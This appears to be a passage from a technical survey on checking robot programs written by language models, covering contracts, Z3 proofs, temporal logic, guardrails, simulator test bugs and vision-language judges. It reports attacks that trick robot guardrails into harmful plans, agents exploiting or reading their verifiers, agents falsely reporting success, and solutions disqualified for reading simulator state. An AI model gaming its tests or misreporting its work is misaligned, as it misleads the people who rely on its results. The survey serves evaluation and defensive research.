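The household study mentioned earlier, in which chained skills made only 19.5% of the planned progress, is evidence that a builder cannot deal with the lower rows by testing each skill and then trusting any program that combines them. Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026) ran the study, *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, in the BEHAVIOR-1K simulator with skills based on π0.5. They first tested each skill separately, starting from the point where a human demonstration of that skill had begun. Picking up an object worked in 28 of 29 trials, opening a door in 7 of 7 and driving to an object in 27 of 35.

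An agent then combined the same skills in thirty runs, with reference plans of 4 to 26 steps. The robot completed half the steps for turning on a radio and none for hiding Easter eggs. One person scored these runs from video and gave no credit for alternative plans, so the 19.5% average is probably somewhat too low.

The drop is larger than the skills' failure rate in separate trials would explain. In those trials, the skills succeeded 87% of the time overall. At that rate, the robot would have completed about 45% of the steps in plans of these lengths, even if every failure had ended the run. It did much worse, although the agent could retry and replan.

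When a sequence of learned skills fails, the main reason is that one skill ends in a state from which the next did not learn to start. The driving skill may stop with a can in view but out of reach, whereas in the demonstrations of picking up, the can was always close to the hand. Opening a door may push the next object out of the camera's view. In both cases the first skill has done what its name describes, so a reader who sees `move_to("can")` followed by `pick_up_from("can")` finds nothing wrong.

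A chain of skills can lose less than this. In *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026), a robot moved on to the next of three skills only when the current one had passed its success test. The skills succeeded in 95.6%, 91.2% and 98.5% of the cases in which they started, which gives 86% for the whole chain. Each rate was within 3 percentage points of the skill's rate when run alone. This shows that a handoff between learned skills can work almost without loss, though most household tasks need far more than three steps.

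### Conditions before and after each call

The remedy is to write down what must be true before a skill starts and after it ends, and to check both during the run:

```python
def pick_up(name):
    require(distance_to(name) < 0.6)           # before
    vla(f"pick up the {name}", stop_when=lambda: is_holding(name))
    require(is_holding(name))                  # after
```

Here `require` stops the program if the condition is false. A reader can also compare the conditions of different skills. *Autonomous Integration and Improvement of Robotic Assembly using Skill Graph Representations* (2026) allows one skill to follow another only if the end condition of the first implies the start condition of the second. A driving skill that ends within 0.5 metres of the can is allowed before `pick_up`, but one that guarantees only that the can is visible is not.

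Rui and colleagues tried a simple version by changing the end condition for driving from being in the right area to being within arm's reach. The check found 12 more cases in which the robot wasn't ready for the next skill and led to 25 more attempts to drive closer. The radio task now worked. Most of the remaining failures came from skills that couldn't complete their movement from their starting state, which a check can detect but not fix.

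BATON, the system described in *Don't Drop the BATON* (Xu, Shang and Ferrara, 2026), also tries to correct the state. Before the program calls the VLA, a second model checks the wrist camera's image to see whether the scene is ready. If it isn't, the agent repositions the arm or the objects. Between two subtasks, the system checks whether the first has left something in the way of the second. It also chooses a way of doing the current subtask that suits the next one, because a grasp can succeed and still be wrong for what follows. Xu and colleagues cite a study of nine grasping policies that all succeeded about 95% of the time on the first subtask but between 0% and 78% of the time on the one after it.

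The agent practises each subtask separately before joining them. If one stage takes three attempts on average, five stages practised separately take about 15, while solving all five in a single run would take around 3⁵ = 243. On RoboMemArena, a benchmark of household tasks that take about a thousand steps, BATON improved the task success rate by 37.7% over the best earlier system. The separate practice probably accounts for part of that gain, so the figure doesn't measure how much the conditions achieved alone.

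BATON's conditions are sentences, and a model decides from a picture whether they are true. A reader can see what the system will check and when, but needs test results to know how often the model is right. Measured conditions such as `distance_to(name) < 0.6` and formal proofs have a milder form of the same weakness. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) notes that such proofs hold only if the estimates of the robot's surroundings are accurate.

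## Checking a program before it runs

Before the arm moves, software can check a program's text for errors such as a missing grasp, a reversed transform or a target that is too high. The weakest check is a parser, which only confirms that the text is valid Python. The strongest checks can prove that a rule holds in every possible run, but only if someone has written the right rule and made correct assumptions about the cameras and motors.

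### Parsing and rules on the syntax tree

A parser turns the program into a syntax tree, in which every call, loop and condition is a node with its parts below it. The stacking program that never closed its gripper passes this check because its syntax is valid.

Further rules can search the tree for suspicious patterns. For example, a rule could report any program that opens the gripper over a target without an earlier `close_gripper()`. That would catch the skipped grasp, but it would also accept a program with these lines:

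```python
if False:
    close_gripper()
```

A program's syntax tree can contain a call that never runs. Rules that check the tree can therefore prove facts about the code's form, but they only suggest how it will behave.

Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, applied a large set of these rules to programs that control a steel mill rather than a robot. A hot slab passes through rollers several times. For each pass, the program sets the thickness to remove, the waiting time and the rolling speed. A language model, usually Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the programs and revised them using results from a simulator.

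The audit makes 29 checks on each syntax tree. Some reject imports, file access and calls that execute text as code. Others look for missing return values, divisions without a guard against zero, outputs that the code never limits to the permitted range, and controllers that do not use the slab's thickness.

None of the 174 controllers in the audit had a serious finding, but 45% received a warning for an unguarded division. This warning does not prove a fault, because the divisor may never be zero. The best controller received a warning partly because the list of permitted names left out helper functions it defined itself. Controllers with more warnings scored slightly better in simulation, since better programs tended to be longer and triggered more rules. Reading the warnings is therefore more useful than ranking programs by how many they have.

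### Types and contracts

A type checker compares the kind of each value with the kind that a function accepts. Ordinary Python types do not help much here, because a height in metres and an angle in degrees are both just numbers. A builder can define narrower types that include the unit and the coordinate frame:

```python
T: Transform[Camera, Base]         # takes camera points, returns base points
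p_camera: Point[Camera]

p_base = T @ p_camera              # accepted
p_base = inverse(T) @ p_camera     # rejected: inverse(T) takes base points
```

Inverting a transform swaps its two labels, so the checker rejects the reversed calculation that put a cube 40 centimetres behind the robot. It can also reject `r_yaw + 90`, because the 90 has no unit. If positions and distances have separate types, it can reject `gz + rz`, which adds two positions, but accept `gz + green_h / 2`, which moves a position by a distance.

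The checker assumes the labels are correct, so it cannot detect a matrix stored the wrong way round. It would also accept `gz + green_h + red_h / 2` as the stacking height. The units and frames are correct, but `gz` is already the height of the green cube's centre, so the arm would release the red cube too high by half the green cube's height.

A *contract* adds conditions that must hold before and after a call, like the `require` lines in the earlier skill example. The contract for `get_height` might guarantee a result between 0.02 and 0.10 metres, and the contract for `place_on` might require that the gripper holds something. A static checker determines whether these conditions follow from the preceding calls, instead of testing them during a run. If `grasp` can fail, the checker rejects a program that calls `place_on` right after it and accepts one that first tests `is_holding`.

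This check proves only that the program calls the functions as their contracts require. The builder still has to test that the functions themselves meet those contracts, or have the harness check their results.

### A height limit for the cube program

Suppose a shelf hangs over the table, so the fingertips must never go higher than 0.45 metres. The stacking program now uses a clearance of 10 centimetres instead of 15. As before, the centre of each cube lies between 0 and 0.30 metres above the table, and each cube is 0.02 to 0.10 metres tall.

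The earlier range for `target_z` came from *interval analysis*, which carries the lowest and highest possible values through the arithmetic. The same method gives the range of the approach point:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| `target_z = gz + green_h / 2 + red_h / 2` | 0 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 m | 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.40 m |
| Approach point, `target_z + 0.10` | 0.12 m | 0.50 m |

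The final position is always below the ceiling, but the approach point above it may not be. A reviewer who checked only `target_z` would miss the problem.

A *constraint solver* such as Z3 can answer the same question by searching for a violation:

```python
from z3 import Reals, Solver

gz, gh, rh = Reals("gz gh rh")
s = Solver()
s.add(gz >= 0, gz <= 0.30)
s.add(gh >= 0.02, gh <= 0.10, rh >= 0.02, rh <= 0.10)
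s.add(gz + gh/2 + rh/2 + 0.10 > 0.45)    # the limit is broken
print(s.check())                         # sat: a violation exists
```

The limit is broken, for example, when the green cube is at 0.30 metres and both cubes are 0.10 metres tall, which puts the approach point at 0.50 metres. If no combination of values broke the limit, the solver would print `unsat`, which would prove that the limit holds for all permitted values.

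The solver can also use relationships between values. If the green cube always stands on the table, its centre is at half its height, and the approach point never exceeds 0.25 metres. Given this relationship, the solver proves the limit for the original program. Simple interval analysis would still give 0.50 metres if it kept the original range for `gz`, because it treats the three measurements as independent.

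If the green cube may stand on a box, the program needs a guard:

```python
target_z = gz + green_h / 2 + red_h / 2
if not (target_z + 0.10 <= 0.45):
    stop("The stack would be too high.")
open_gripper()
# then grasp and place the red cube as before
```

Here `stop` ends the program, so the robot continues only if `target_z` is at most 0.35 metres. With this condition added, the solver finds no violation. The lift above the red cube's old position also passes, since it reaches at most 0.40 metres.

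The guard comes before the grasp because, if it came just before the approach, the arm would stop with the cube in its fingers. The proof would be equally valid in either position. The wording of the condition also matters, because a failed depth measurement can produce the special value "not a number", and Python treats every ordinary size comparison with that value as false. The guard `if target_z + 0.10 > 0.45` would therefore let the program continue after such a failure. The solver would not detect this problem, because its real numbers do not include that value.

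The proof covers only the heights that the program sends to `move_to`. The camera may report a height that is within the range but 2 centimetres off. The gripper points down, so the hand and wrist are above the fingertips and could hit the shelf even when the fingertips are below 0.45 metres. The motion planner may also choose a path that rises above both its endpoints. The proof also does not show that the fingers hold the cube or that the stack will stay up.

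### Proofs about 174 controllers

Siboni and colleagues checked all their steel controllers with Z3. Their software translated each program's arithmetic and branches into constraints. For a rule such as "roll more slowly when the force is higher", it translated the program twice, let only the force differ between the two copies, and compared their speeds.

| Rule | Proved | Counterexample found | Left to tests |
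|---|---|---|---|
| Never roll the slab thinner than the target | 174 | 0 | 0 |
| Never exceed the mill's limit for one pass | 174 | 0 | 0 |
| Never request a negative reduction | 174 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait longer when the steel's grains are smaller | 98 | 0 | 76 |
| Roll more slowly when the force is higher | 45 | 2 | 127 |
| Remove more from a thicker slab | 0 | 0 | 174 |

The whole audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per controller, so a builder could run it after every edit. When the translator could not handle part of a program, the audit tested the rule on 207 inputs instead. Those tests are much weaker evidence, and they missed a violation in the best controller.

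An earlier version of the prover had a faulty translator and "proved" the last rule in the table for 63 controllers. When the translator reached an assignment it could not handle, it kept the variable's old value, so Z3 checked the rule with a constant that the program never used. The best controller was among the 63, but it breaks the rule by removing 2.0 millimetres from a slab 7.00 millimetres thick and only 0.7 from one 7.05 millimetres thick. The corrected translator treats the variable's value as unknown after such an assignment.

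The same jump caused a failure that no rule covered. The mill simulator ignores reductions of less than 1 millimetre, so a controller that requests 0.7 millimetres changes nothing, receives the same measurements and repeats the request until the run ends. The best controller failed to finish 5 of 42 jobs outside its training conditions. It broke no safety rules, because it never rolled a slab too thin. Siboni and colleagues point out that one more rule would have caught the fault, by requiring the controller to request at least 1 millimetre whenever that much remains and the mill allows it.

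The rules covered only the controller's actions, not the resulting force and torque. In 81 test cases, this controller exceeded the mill's force and torque limits 13 times, compared with 4 times for a simple controller written by people.

### Rules about the order of events

Temporal logic can express rules about order, such as "if you see a pedestrian, do not drive in the next step":

G(pedestrian → X ¬drive)

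In temporal logic, G means "always", X means "in the next step" and ¬ means "not". A *model checker* tests whether an automaton, a state machine that represents the program, satisfies a formula written with these symbols. *Automaton-Based Representations of Task Knowledge from Generative Language Models* (2022) applied this method to controllers that software built from a language model's text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (2023) used the results of such checks to train the language model.

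In *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (2024), Yang, Ward and colleagues extended the approach to executable robot programs. Their software parses the program, uses a fixed procedure to turn each `if`, loop and function call into a small automaton, and joins the pieces. It combines the result with a model of the surroundings in which any sensor reading can change at any step. The model checker then searches every possible sequence for one that breaks the rule.

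They asked GPT-4o-mini to write programs for turning right at an intersection. One had a fault like this:

```python
if pedestrian_observed():
    stop()
drive()        # another pedestrian may have arrived
```

The model checker returned a *counterexample*, a sequence of events in which a second pedestrian appears after the robot has stopped. In another task, a robot had to fetch a backpack and was allowed to ask for help only while a person and the backpack were both in the room. In the counterexample, which testers could easily overlook, a person takes the backpack and answers "no", and the robot then asks the next person about a backpack that is gone.

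These automata contain only true-or-false facts, so checking them would not reveal a wrong stacking height. "Next" in a formula means the next step of the program, not the next second, so if one `drive()` command lasts two seconds, the formula does not cover a person who steps out halfway through.

Yang and colleagues also offer a theorem that lets a builder join verified programs without checking the combination from scratch, provided the step from one program to the next never breaks a rule. The theorem holds for rules that compare one step with the next, as all the rules in their experiments do. They state it for safety rules in general, but it fails for rules that depend on what happened more than one step earlier. One such rule is "after picking up a knife, never approach a person until you have put it down". Suppose one program picks up a knife and ends, and the next looks for a person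 and then approaches. Each program satisfies the rule alone, and so does the step between them, but together they break it.

The researchers then trained GPT-4o-mini on 100 examples of programs that had passed. On tasks for two other robots, the probability that a new program obeyed the rules rose by an average of 30 percent. This figure doesn't measure whether the programs were useful, because a program could obey every rule against driving by never driving at all.

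The same logic can check plans, which are lists of actions rather than code. RoboGuard, the system in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), uses a separate, trusted language model to turn general safety rules into formulas about the objects and places in the current scene. It then checks the robot's plan against these formulas and produces a version that obeys them. Li and colleagues report that RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from over 92% to below 3% under the strongest attacks, which used requests worded to trick the robot into causing harm.

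### Missing information and unsafe requests

A program can satisfy every rule and still fail because nobody knew that a drawer was locked. *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a system called NeSyRo. A language model writes a specification of the task and a program, and the Z3 solver checks the program against the specification. If the check fails, the model revises the program.

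NeSyRo then goes through the program's calls one by one. A planner checks whether each call's preconditions follow from the known facts and returns 1 or 0. A small language model estimates how plausible the call is, and NeSyRo multiplies the two numbers. If the product is too low, NeSyRo writes a short program to gather information, for instance by testing whether the drawer opens. That program must pass the same checks before the robot runs it. NeSyRo then uses the new information to rewrite the doubtful call.

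On a real robot arm with some of the relevant facts withheld, NeSyRo succeeded in 57.5% of trials, compared with 10.6% for Code as Policies. It made 7 irreversible mistakes, and Code as Policies made 53. Even with all the facts available from the start, NeSyRo succeeded in only 68.8% of trials. In tasks that required pressing a light switch, it succeeded in 20% of trials whether or not facts were withheld, because the arm often failed to press the switch properly.

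Most of the improvement came from gathering information rather than from the solver. Across the 12 simulated settings with missing facts, Code as Policies averaged 23%, a version that added only a solver check averaged 25%, and NeSyRo averaged 63%. This makes sense because a solver cannot detect that a drawer is locked if neither the program nor the specification mentions the lock. These tests mostly used GPT-4o-mini. With OpenAI's o3, a stronger model, NeSyRo still did better, succeeding in 75% of long simulated tasks compared with 45% for Code as Policies.

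*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeGate, which checks the request itself before a model writes any code. A language model lists the hazards of the task, the surroundings and the person concerned, and the system matches them to templates that people have written. SafeGate then applies fixed rules. It rejects the request if a severe hazard cannot be prevented, asks for help if important information or a template is missing, and otherwise accepts the request.

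For an accepted request, SafeGate writes a contract that sets conditions for the whole task, conditions for particular actions and reasons to stop at once. If the task is to serve hot coffee, the contract might require the robot to keep the cup level, hand it over only to somebody who is awake, and stop if a child comes close. SafeGate steps through the proposed plan and tracks where the robot is, what it is holding and which doors are open. It uses the Z3 solver to check the contract's conditions.

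In a test with 230 commands, SafeGate accepted none of the 100 unsafe ones and 77 of the 83 safe ones (92.8%). RoboGuard accepted 39 of the unsafe commands. GPT-4o with a suitable prompt accepted no unsafe commands, but only 43 of the safe ones. SafeGate did worse on ambiguous commands, asking for clarification in 28% of cases, compared with 91% for GPT-4o. The test covered only the decision on each command, so it didn't measure how well the contracts or the Z3 check work. Obi and colleagues give only qualitative results for those, from a real robot.

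### Proofs of the wrong thing

Later tests of RoboGuard show how a correct check can approve a harmful plan. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, found that 5.7% of attacks succeeded on RoboGuard's own benchmark and 9.3% on longer instructions that mostly mixed harmless and harmful requests. They were promoting a rival system, but they traced every harmful plan that got through to an incorrect formula. In one case, the robot was supposed to avoid leaving an oven on with its door open. The language model wrote a rule that forbade switching the oven *off*, so the dangerous plan complied with the rule and passed the check.

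Other attacks defeat RoboGuard more often. In a benchmark that Li and colleagues cite, RoboGuard reduced the success rate of one automated attack from 81% to 31%, but attacks that disguised a request's harmful purpose still succeeded 94% of the time.

*Planetarium* (2024) measured how often a language model writes the wrong specification. The model had to translate a description in ordinary language into a planning problem, a file that lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. GPT-4o produced files that a planner could solve in 94.4% of cases, but only 24.8% were correct. A planner cannot check whether a solvable problem is the one the user meant. If the file's goal is to have the green cube on top of the red one, the planner can solve it even if the user wanted the opposite. The test covered three simple planning domains and an old model, so the 24.8% does not show how accurate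 current models are.

Software can catch some bad rules. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used a language model to turn written policies for software agents into formal rules. Ordinary software rejected rules that had invalid syntax, contradicted each other or had no effect. Another language model judged whether the remaining rules matched the original text.

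Rules can also be too strict. When the researchers replayed ordinary tasks from a medical-records benchmark, the generated rules blocked 85 of 86 runs that tried to change a record, although these runs came from a system that already had hand-written safeguards. Some of the blocked runs may have violated the policy, but the study measured how much of the policy the rules covered and did not test whether the agent could still do its work. A builder should therefore test a specification on examples it must accept as well as examples it must reject.

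Some static checks are a poor guide to how a program will behave on a factory controller. *SemaPLC* (2026) presents a system that writes programs for programmable logic controllers, the computers that run factory equipment. Its static score comes from 502 checks across 65 tasks, such as whether the program contains a required call or a particular number. The systems compared were within 10 points of each other on this score. But when the programs ran on a live controller, SemaPLC's output matched the reference 52.2% of the time on average, compared with 22.4% to 31.4% for the other systems.

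Part of that gap comes from programs that do not compile but can still score points on the static checks. The live test is also strict, counting only exactly equal values as a match. Even allowing for both, the static score is not a good substitute for running the program.

A full proof can still fail to catch a program that does nothing. Li and colleagues describe a benchmark in which sabotaged controllers that never finish their computation would have satisfied an obvious rule about valve safety, because a controller that hangs does not open the wrong valve. A specification therefore also needs a rule about progress, such as "the robot eventually releases the cube or reports a failure". Such a rule usually needs assumptions about the surroundings. For example, a careful driving program cannot be guaranteed to reach its destination if pedestrians may keep crossing forever.

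### What can be proved about a neural policy

Provers can handle some neural networks too. In many networks, each neuron computes max(0, x), where x is a weighted sum of its inputs. The neuron has two branches, one that returns zero and one that returns x, and a prover can track ranges through them as it did for `target_z`. But a network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of branches, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a prover has to rule out huge groups of them at once.

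In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues did this for networks of that size that generate collision-avoidance advice for aircraft. Each network has five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. They proved, for example, that within stated ranges many of the networks never output "clear" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Later tools have verified image classifiers with millions of parameters, but usually for the narrower question of whether small changes to one particular image can alter the answer.

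Robot policies such as RT-2 and ScaleVLA have tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Siboni and colleagues state that their formal audit does not apply to neural policies. They mention VIPER, a 2018 method that trains a decision tree to imitate a neural policy and then verifies the tree. The proof holds only for the tree, so the builder has to use the tree to control the robot instead of the original network.

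Camera input makes it hard even to state the rule. The aircraft networks receive a distance as a number, so a formula can define "close". A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is 150,528 numbers, and nobody has a formula for exactly which such images show a hand near the gripper.

Some guarantees do not depend on the size of the network. If ordinary code limits every action to a maximum speed before it reaches the motors, a prover can examine that code and treat the network's output as unknown. The height proof treated the detector behind `get_pose` similarly, assuming only that the reported heights stay within a range. It could establish more about the robot's movements because the guard and the formula for the target were in the program rather than inside the network.

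## Testing programs in simulation and judging the result

Checking the program's text cannot show that the cubes will stay stacked. Somebody has to run the program, usually in a physics simulator, and then decide whether the robot did the job. A simulator makes it easy to repeat the run hundreds of times. Judging the runs correctly is harder, because simulator tests, models and people all produce some wrong verdicts.

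### What 30 successes establish

The basic procedure is a loop:

```python
passed = 0
for seed in held_out_seeds:      # layouts the writing model has never seen
    simulator.reset(seed)        # new positions, sizes, friction, lighting
    run(program)
    passed += judge(simulator)
```

Each seed sets a starting state. For the stacking program, the seeds should vary the cubes' positions, angles and sizes, the friction, and the errors in the camera's measurements. But Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Faster and Better?*, found that in the benchmark RoboTwin the same seed can place clutter differently depending on how many episodes have already run. A harness should save the complete scene of every failed run, because the seed alone may not be enough to reproduce the failure.

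If a program's true failure rate is p, the probability that it succeeds in 30 of 30 runs is (1 − p)³⁰. This is 4.2% for p = 10% and 5% for p = 9.5%. After 30 successes, the tester can therefore rule out failure rates above roughly 10% at 95% confidence, but can't rule out that the program drops one stack in twelve. As a rule of thumb, n runs without a failure rule out rates above 3/n, so a limit of 1% takes about 300 runs. The calculation assumes that the test scenes resemble the ones the robot will meet, so tests with only dry cubes don't limit the failure rate for wet ones.

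It also assumes that nobody chose the program because it passed these same 30 cases. Suppose an agent writes 20 drafts, each of which fails 10% of the time. The chance that at least one passes all 30 cases is 1 − (1 − 0.042)²⁰, or 58%. The agent would keep that draft, but its perfect score would be very weak evidence that the program is reliable. The final score therefore has to come from cases that the agent did not use to write or select the program.

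Published comparisons often rest on too few runs. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, note that researchers typically compare policies on 20 to 30 real trials, too few to tell with confidence which is better. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, could not confirm that most reported gains on LIBERO are statistically significant. A small network that could not read the instruction also matched or nearly matched the best published LIBERO scores. The held-back cases should therefore include scenes where several tasks are possible, so that a program has to follow the instruction to succeed.

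### Tests on the simulator's state

Most simulated benchmarks judge a run with a short function that reads exact positions from the simulator. For the instruction to place an object on a stand, RoboTwin 2.0 uses a test like this:

```python
def success():
    return (horizontal_distance("mouse", "stand") < 0.03
            and left_gripper_command == "open"
            and right_gripper_command == "open")
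```

The success test does not check the object's height. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot hold a computer mouse 21 centimetres above the stand and send the command to open the gripper. The test reported success on the next simulation step, before the fingers had released the mouse.

Song and colleagues searched for such errors with a language model. The model separately described what the instruction requires and what the test accepts, then built situations in which the two should differ and ran the original test on them. A second model, which never saw the code, judged the resulting pictures. Across 142 tasks in three benchmarks, the method found 61 defects in 49 tasks, and two human annotators confirmed all of them. Forty of the defects let incomplete work pass, and the other 21 made correct work fail. The true number is probably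 higher, since the model proposed at most four situations per task.

The direction of the errors depends on the benchmark. In RoboCasa365, 17 of 18 defects cause a test to accept incomplete work, such as a straw lying across the rim of a cup instead of inside it. In RoboDojo, 9 of 12 cause a test to reject correct work. When Song and colleagues repaired the tests and rescored the runs of published policies, up to 9.1% of a policy's verdicts changed, though the policies kept their ranking. The changes were far larger on single tasks. On a bell-ringing task, X-VLA's score fell from 95% to 20% because its gripper had often stopped above the bell without touching it. For someone testing one program on one task, errors of that size are a greater concern than the average.

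The wider audit by Chen and colleagues covered seven benchmarks and found 22 bugs and 4 design limitations, including the LIBERO-PRO instruction error described earlier. One test for putting a bottle in a bin counted it as a success when the robot knocked the bottle off the table and it rolled into the target region. Another rejected a shoe that lay on the mat as instructed because of the direction its toe pointed, which the instruction did not mention.

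Such mismatches account for a substantial share of strong agents' failures. Li and colleagues report an analysis by Chu and colleagues of 413 failed episodes of one agent that used OpenRUA, the harness that gives an agent only a terminal. The test required something the instruction did not state in 79 episodes and contradicted the instruction in another 19, which together make up 24% of the failures. The analysis covered only failed episodes, so it does not measure how many successes were false.

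Song and colleagues repaired the tests in three steps. First, they replaced indirect signals with physical measurements, so that a gripper counts as having released an object only when it no longer exerts force on it. Second, they matched the tests' conditions to the instruction. Third, they required the result to last for one second, which rules out a stack of blocks that is already toppling. The repaired tests still had to accept 1,233 successful demonstrations by scripted experts. The researchers also used the situations that had exposed the 61 defects as test cases for checking the tests.

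### Checks written by a model

A new task usually has no ready-made test, so a language model writes one. If the same model also wrote the program, the test may repeat the program's misreading of the task. For example, in the earlier office errand, a test that accepts a spoken answer in any room would pass the program that speaks in the print room.

Agents also misjudge their own work while they are doing it. Li and colleagues describe a robot that dismantles electric-vehicle batteries. In 11 of its 13 failures on the harder task in one mode, the robot falsely reported success, marking screws as removed when they were still in place. In another study, an agent built a test for whether an object had been placed correctly and calibrated it on sixteen episodes. The test later returned success 699 times and was wrong 91% of the time, and the agent stored the results as facts.

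In PyRUA-DataFarm, a system that generates training data, one agent role writes the test and the harness freezes it before another role writes the program. This precaution stops the program's author from loosening the test, but does not help if both roles misread the request in the same way. A separate reviewer also examines every recorded episode.

Researchers can also test the check on deliberate failures. In *Predictive Code Worlds* (Wang, Mai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a check for each subgoal that measures one quantity, such as how far a drawer is open. The check defines one range for success and another for the most likely failure, and returns "unknown" for anything else. During development, the system drops objects or pushes the drawer back on purpose and records whether the check detects the failure. A verdict can influence the robot only after that kind of verdict has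 been right often enough in these trials. The threshold is stricter for "pass" than for "fail", because a wrong "fail" makes the robot repeat a movement, while a wrong "pass" lets it continue with the drawer still shut.

Normal development runs rarely failed at the right moment, so almost no "fail" verdict would have qualified without the deliberate faults. With the qualified checks, success nearly tripled in tests where something undid a subgoal after the robot had completed it. The approach still depends on somebody choosing the right failures to provoke, because a check tested only on dropped bowls may miss a bowl that is upside down.

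### Vision-language models as judges

On a real robot, no function can read exact positions, so developers often show a recording to a vision-language model and ask whether the task succeeded. Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 such judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge recognizes. Guessing scores 0.5, and the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.77. No judge exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks where success depends on proper contact between two parts.

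RoboFAC-7B, a model trained specifically to detect robot failures, shows why balanced accuracy is useful. In one set, it classified all 30 failures correctly but also classified 28 of the 30 successes as failures. Its published accuracy of 80.6% came from data in which about 80% of the attempts had failed, so a program that always output "failure" would have scored nearly the same. All five specialized judges did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest.

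An error rate of this size can make scores too high or too low. Suppose a judge correctly labels 77% of successes and 77% of failures. If a program succeeds in 20 of 100 runs, the judge counts about 15 of the successes and wrongly adds about 18 of the 80 failures. The total is 33 or 34 successes, more than half of them false. If a program succeeds in 95 of 100 runs, the judge counts only about 74 successes. Anyone who has measured the judge's two error rates on their own robot can correct the total, but still won't know which runs succeeded.

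In studies that report which way the judges err, most judges tend to accept failed runs. Li and colleagues calculate that the model that checks RoboTwin 2.0 runs accepted 61 of 101 failures. The judge in a system called Thea was right at 93.3% of 90 checkpoints, and all its errors were false acceptances. Navasardyan and colleagues noticed the same tendency when they informally read one model's reasoning. In one recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. RoboFAC shows that not all judges have this tendency.

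These figures will not fit every current model, because the FailBench panel included none of the strongest models of late 2026. The best judge's score rose from 0.77 to 0.80 when a model first marked the region that decides the outcome and the judge was given only that part of the image. For a peg that stops a millimetre short, a force reading may help more than a stronger model or a cropped image, but the benchmark gave the judges only images.

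A lenient judge does more harm when its verdicts are used to select what to keep. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which training a policy against a learned judge raised the policy's success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but also raised the rate at which it handled the wrong object by 10.9 points. An agent that keeps whichever draft the judge rates highest could develop the same problem, although nobody has measured this systematically for programs.

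People are the usual reference for all these judges, but they are slow and do not always agree. In one study that Li and colleagues cite, three users accepted 80%, 63% and 41% of 30 generated simulated tasks. Wan and colleagues compared about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour, from human ratings to a policy's own uncertainty, and found that verdicts give less information about the task when they need fewer resources and come earlier and more often. A builder can use judges that need few resources to discard bad drafts, and save human review for the runs that determine whether a program is released.

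### When the model can read the test

A coding agent can often read the function that judges its program. This helps it pass faster, but it may learn the quirks of the test instead of the task. *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on RoboDojo. GPT-6 Astra wrote code to control the robot, and after each batch of runs Claude Opus 5.5 revised a collection of reusable functions and notes for GPT-6 Astra to use. Claude could read the test's code and partial scores in one condition, but saw only whether each run had succeeded in the other.

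On 16 of the tasks, the test and the instruction disagreed. One test required the robot to press a blue button exactly twice, between two groups of presses on a red one, which the instruction never said. The researchers rewrote these tests to follow the instructions and judged the same runs again:

| Tasks and test | Second model read the test | It saw only success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| 16 tasks, original test | 51.6% | 27.8% |
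| The same runs, test rewritten to follow the instruction | 45.0% | 47.2% |
| 9 tasks whose test already followed the instruction | 80.6% | 83.3% |
| 10 new tasks, original test | 35.5% | 40.0% |

Functions learned from reading the test scored much higher on the original tests than functions learned without it, but did no better once the tests were rewritten to match the instruction. On the button task, the functions learned from the original test succeeded in all 20 layouts under that test and in none under the rewritten one. Functions learned from the rewritten tests likewise scored 65.0% on those tests but 13.5% on the originals.

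Huang and colleagues checked every changed verdict by hand, but they rewrote the tests themselves and for only one benchmark, so another team might disagree about which requirements are hidden rules and which are reasonable expectations. The results don't justify keeping requirements secret. If the blue button has to be pressed twice, that belongs in the instruction, where the program's author and the inspector can both see it.

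Harnesses protect their tests in different ways. In CodeActionBench, Lyu and colleagues never show the agent the verdict, so they can compare the agent's claim of success with the outcome. *HexaShell* (2026) uses a script to keep test thresholds and simulator positions out of the guidance it stores for later tasks. Instructions alone may not be enough to protect a test. Li and colleagues mention a project that had to disqualify two solutions for reading the simulator's internal state or searching exhaustively for an answer.

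### From simulation to the real robot

Even a perfect judge can only assess what happened in the simulator, where the physics may be wrong. Chen and colleagues found that RoboTwin gives a hammer a mass of 1 gram, compared with 600 grams for a real one. When they corrected the masses in that task, the success rate of a standard vision-language-action (VLA) model fell from 79% to 27%. A program tested with the light hammer could fail for the same reason, because its grip may be too weak to hold a real one.

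Researchers have rarely measured how well programs written by coding agents transfer to hardware. Li and colleagues found two direct comparisons between simulation and real robots. Agentic RSR reconstructs real scenes in simulation. Of the 10 tasks its programs solved there, they also solved 8 on the real robot. With only ten tasks, a true transfer rate anywhere from about 44% to 97% would fit this result. ReSkill rebuilds a task in simulation from one human demonstration, develops a program there and runs it unchanged on the real robot. Across eight tasks, its programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials (90%) and 62 of 80 real ones (78%).

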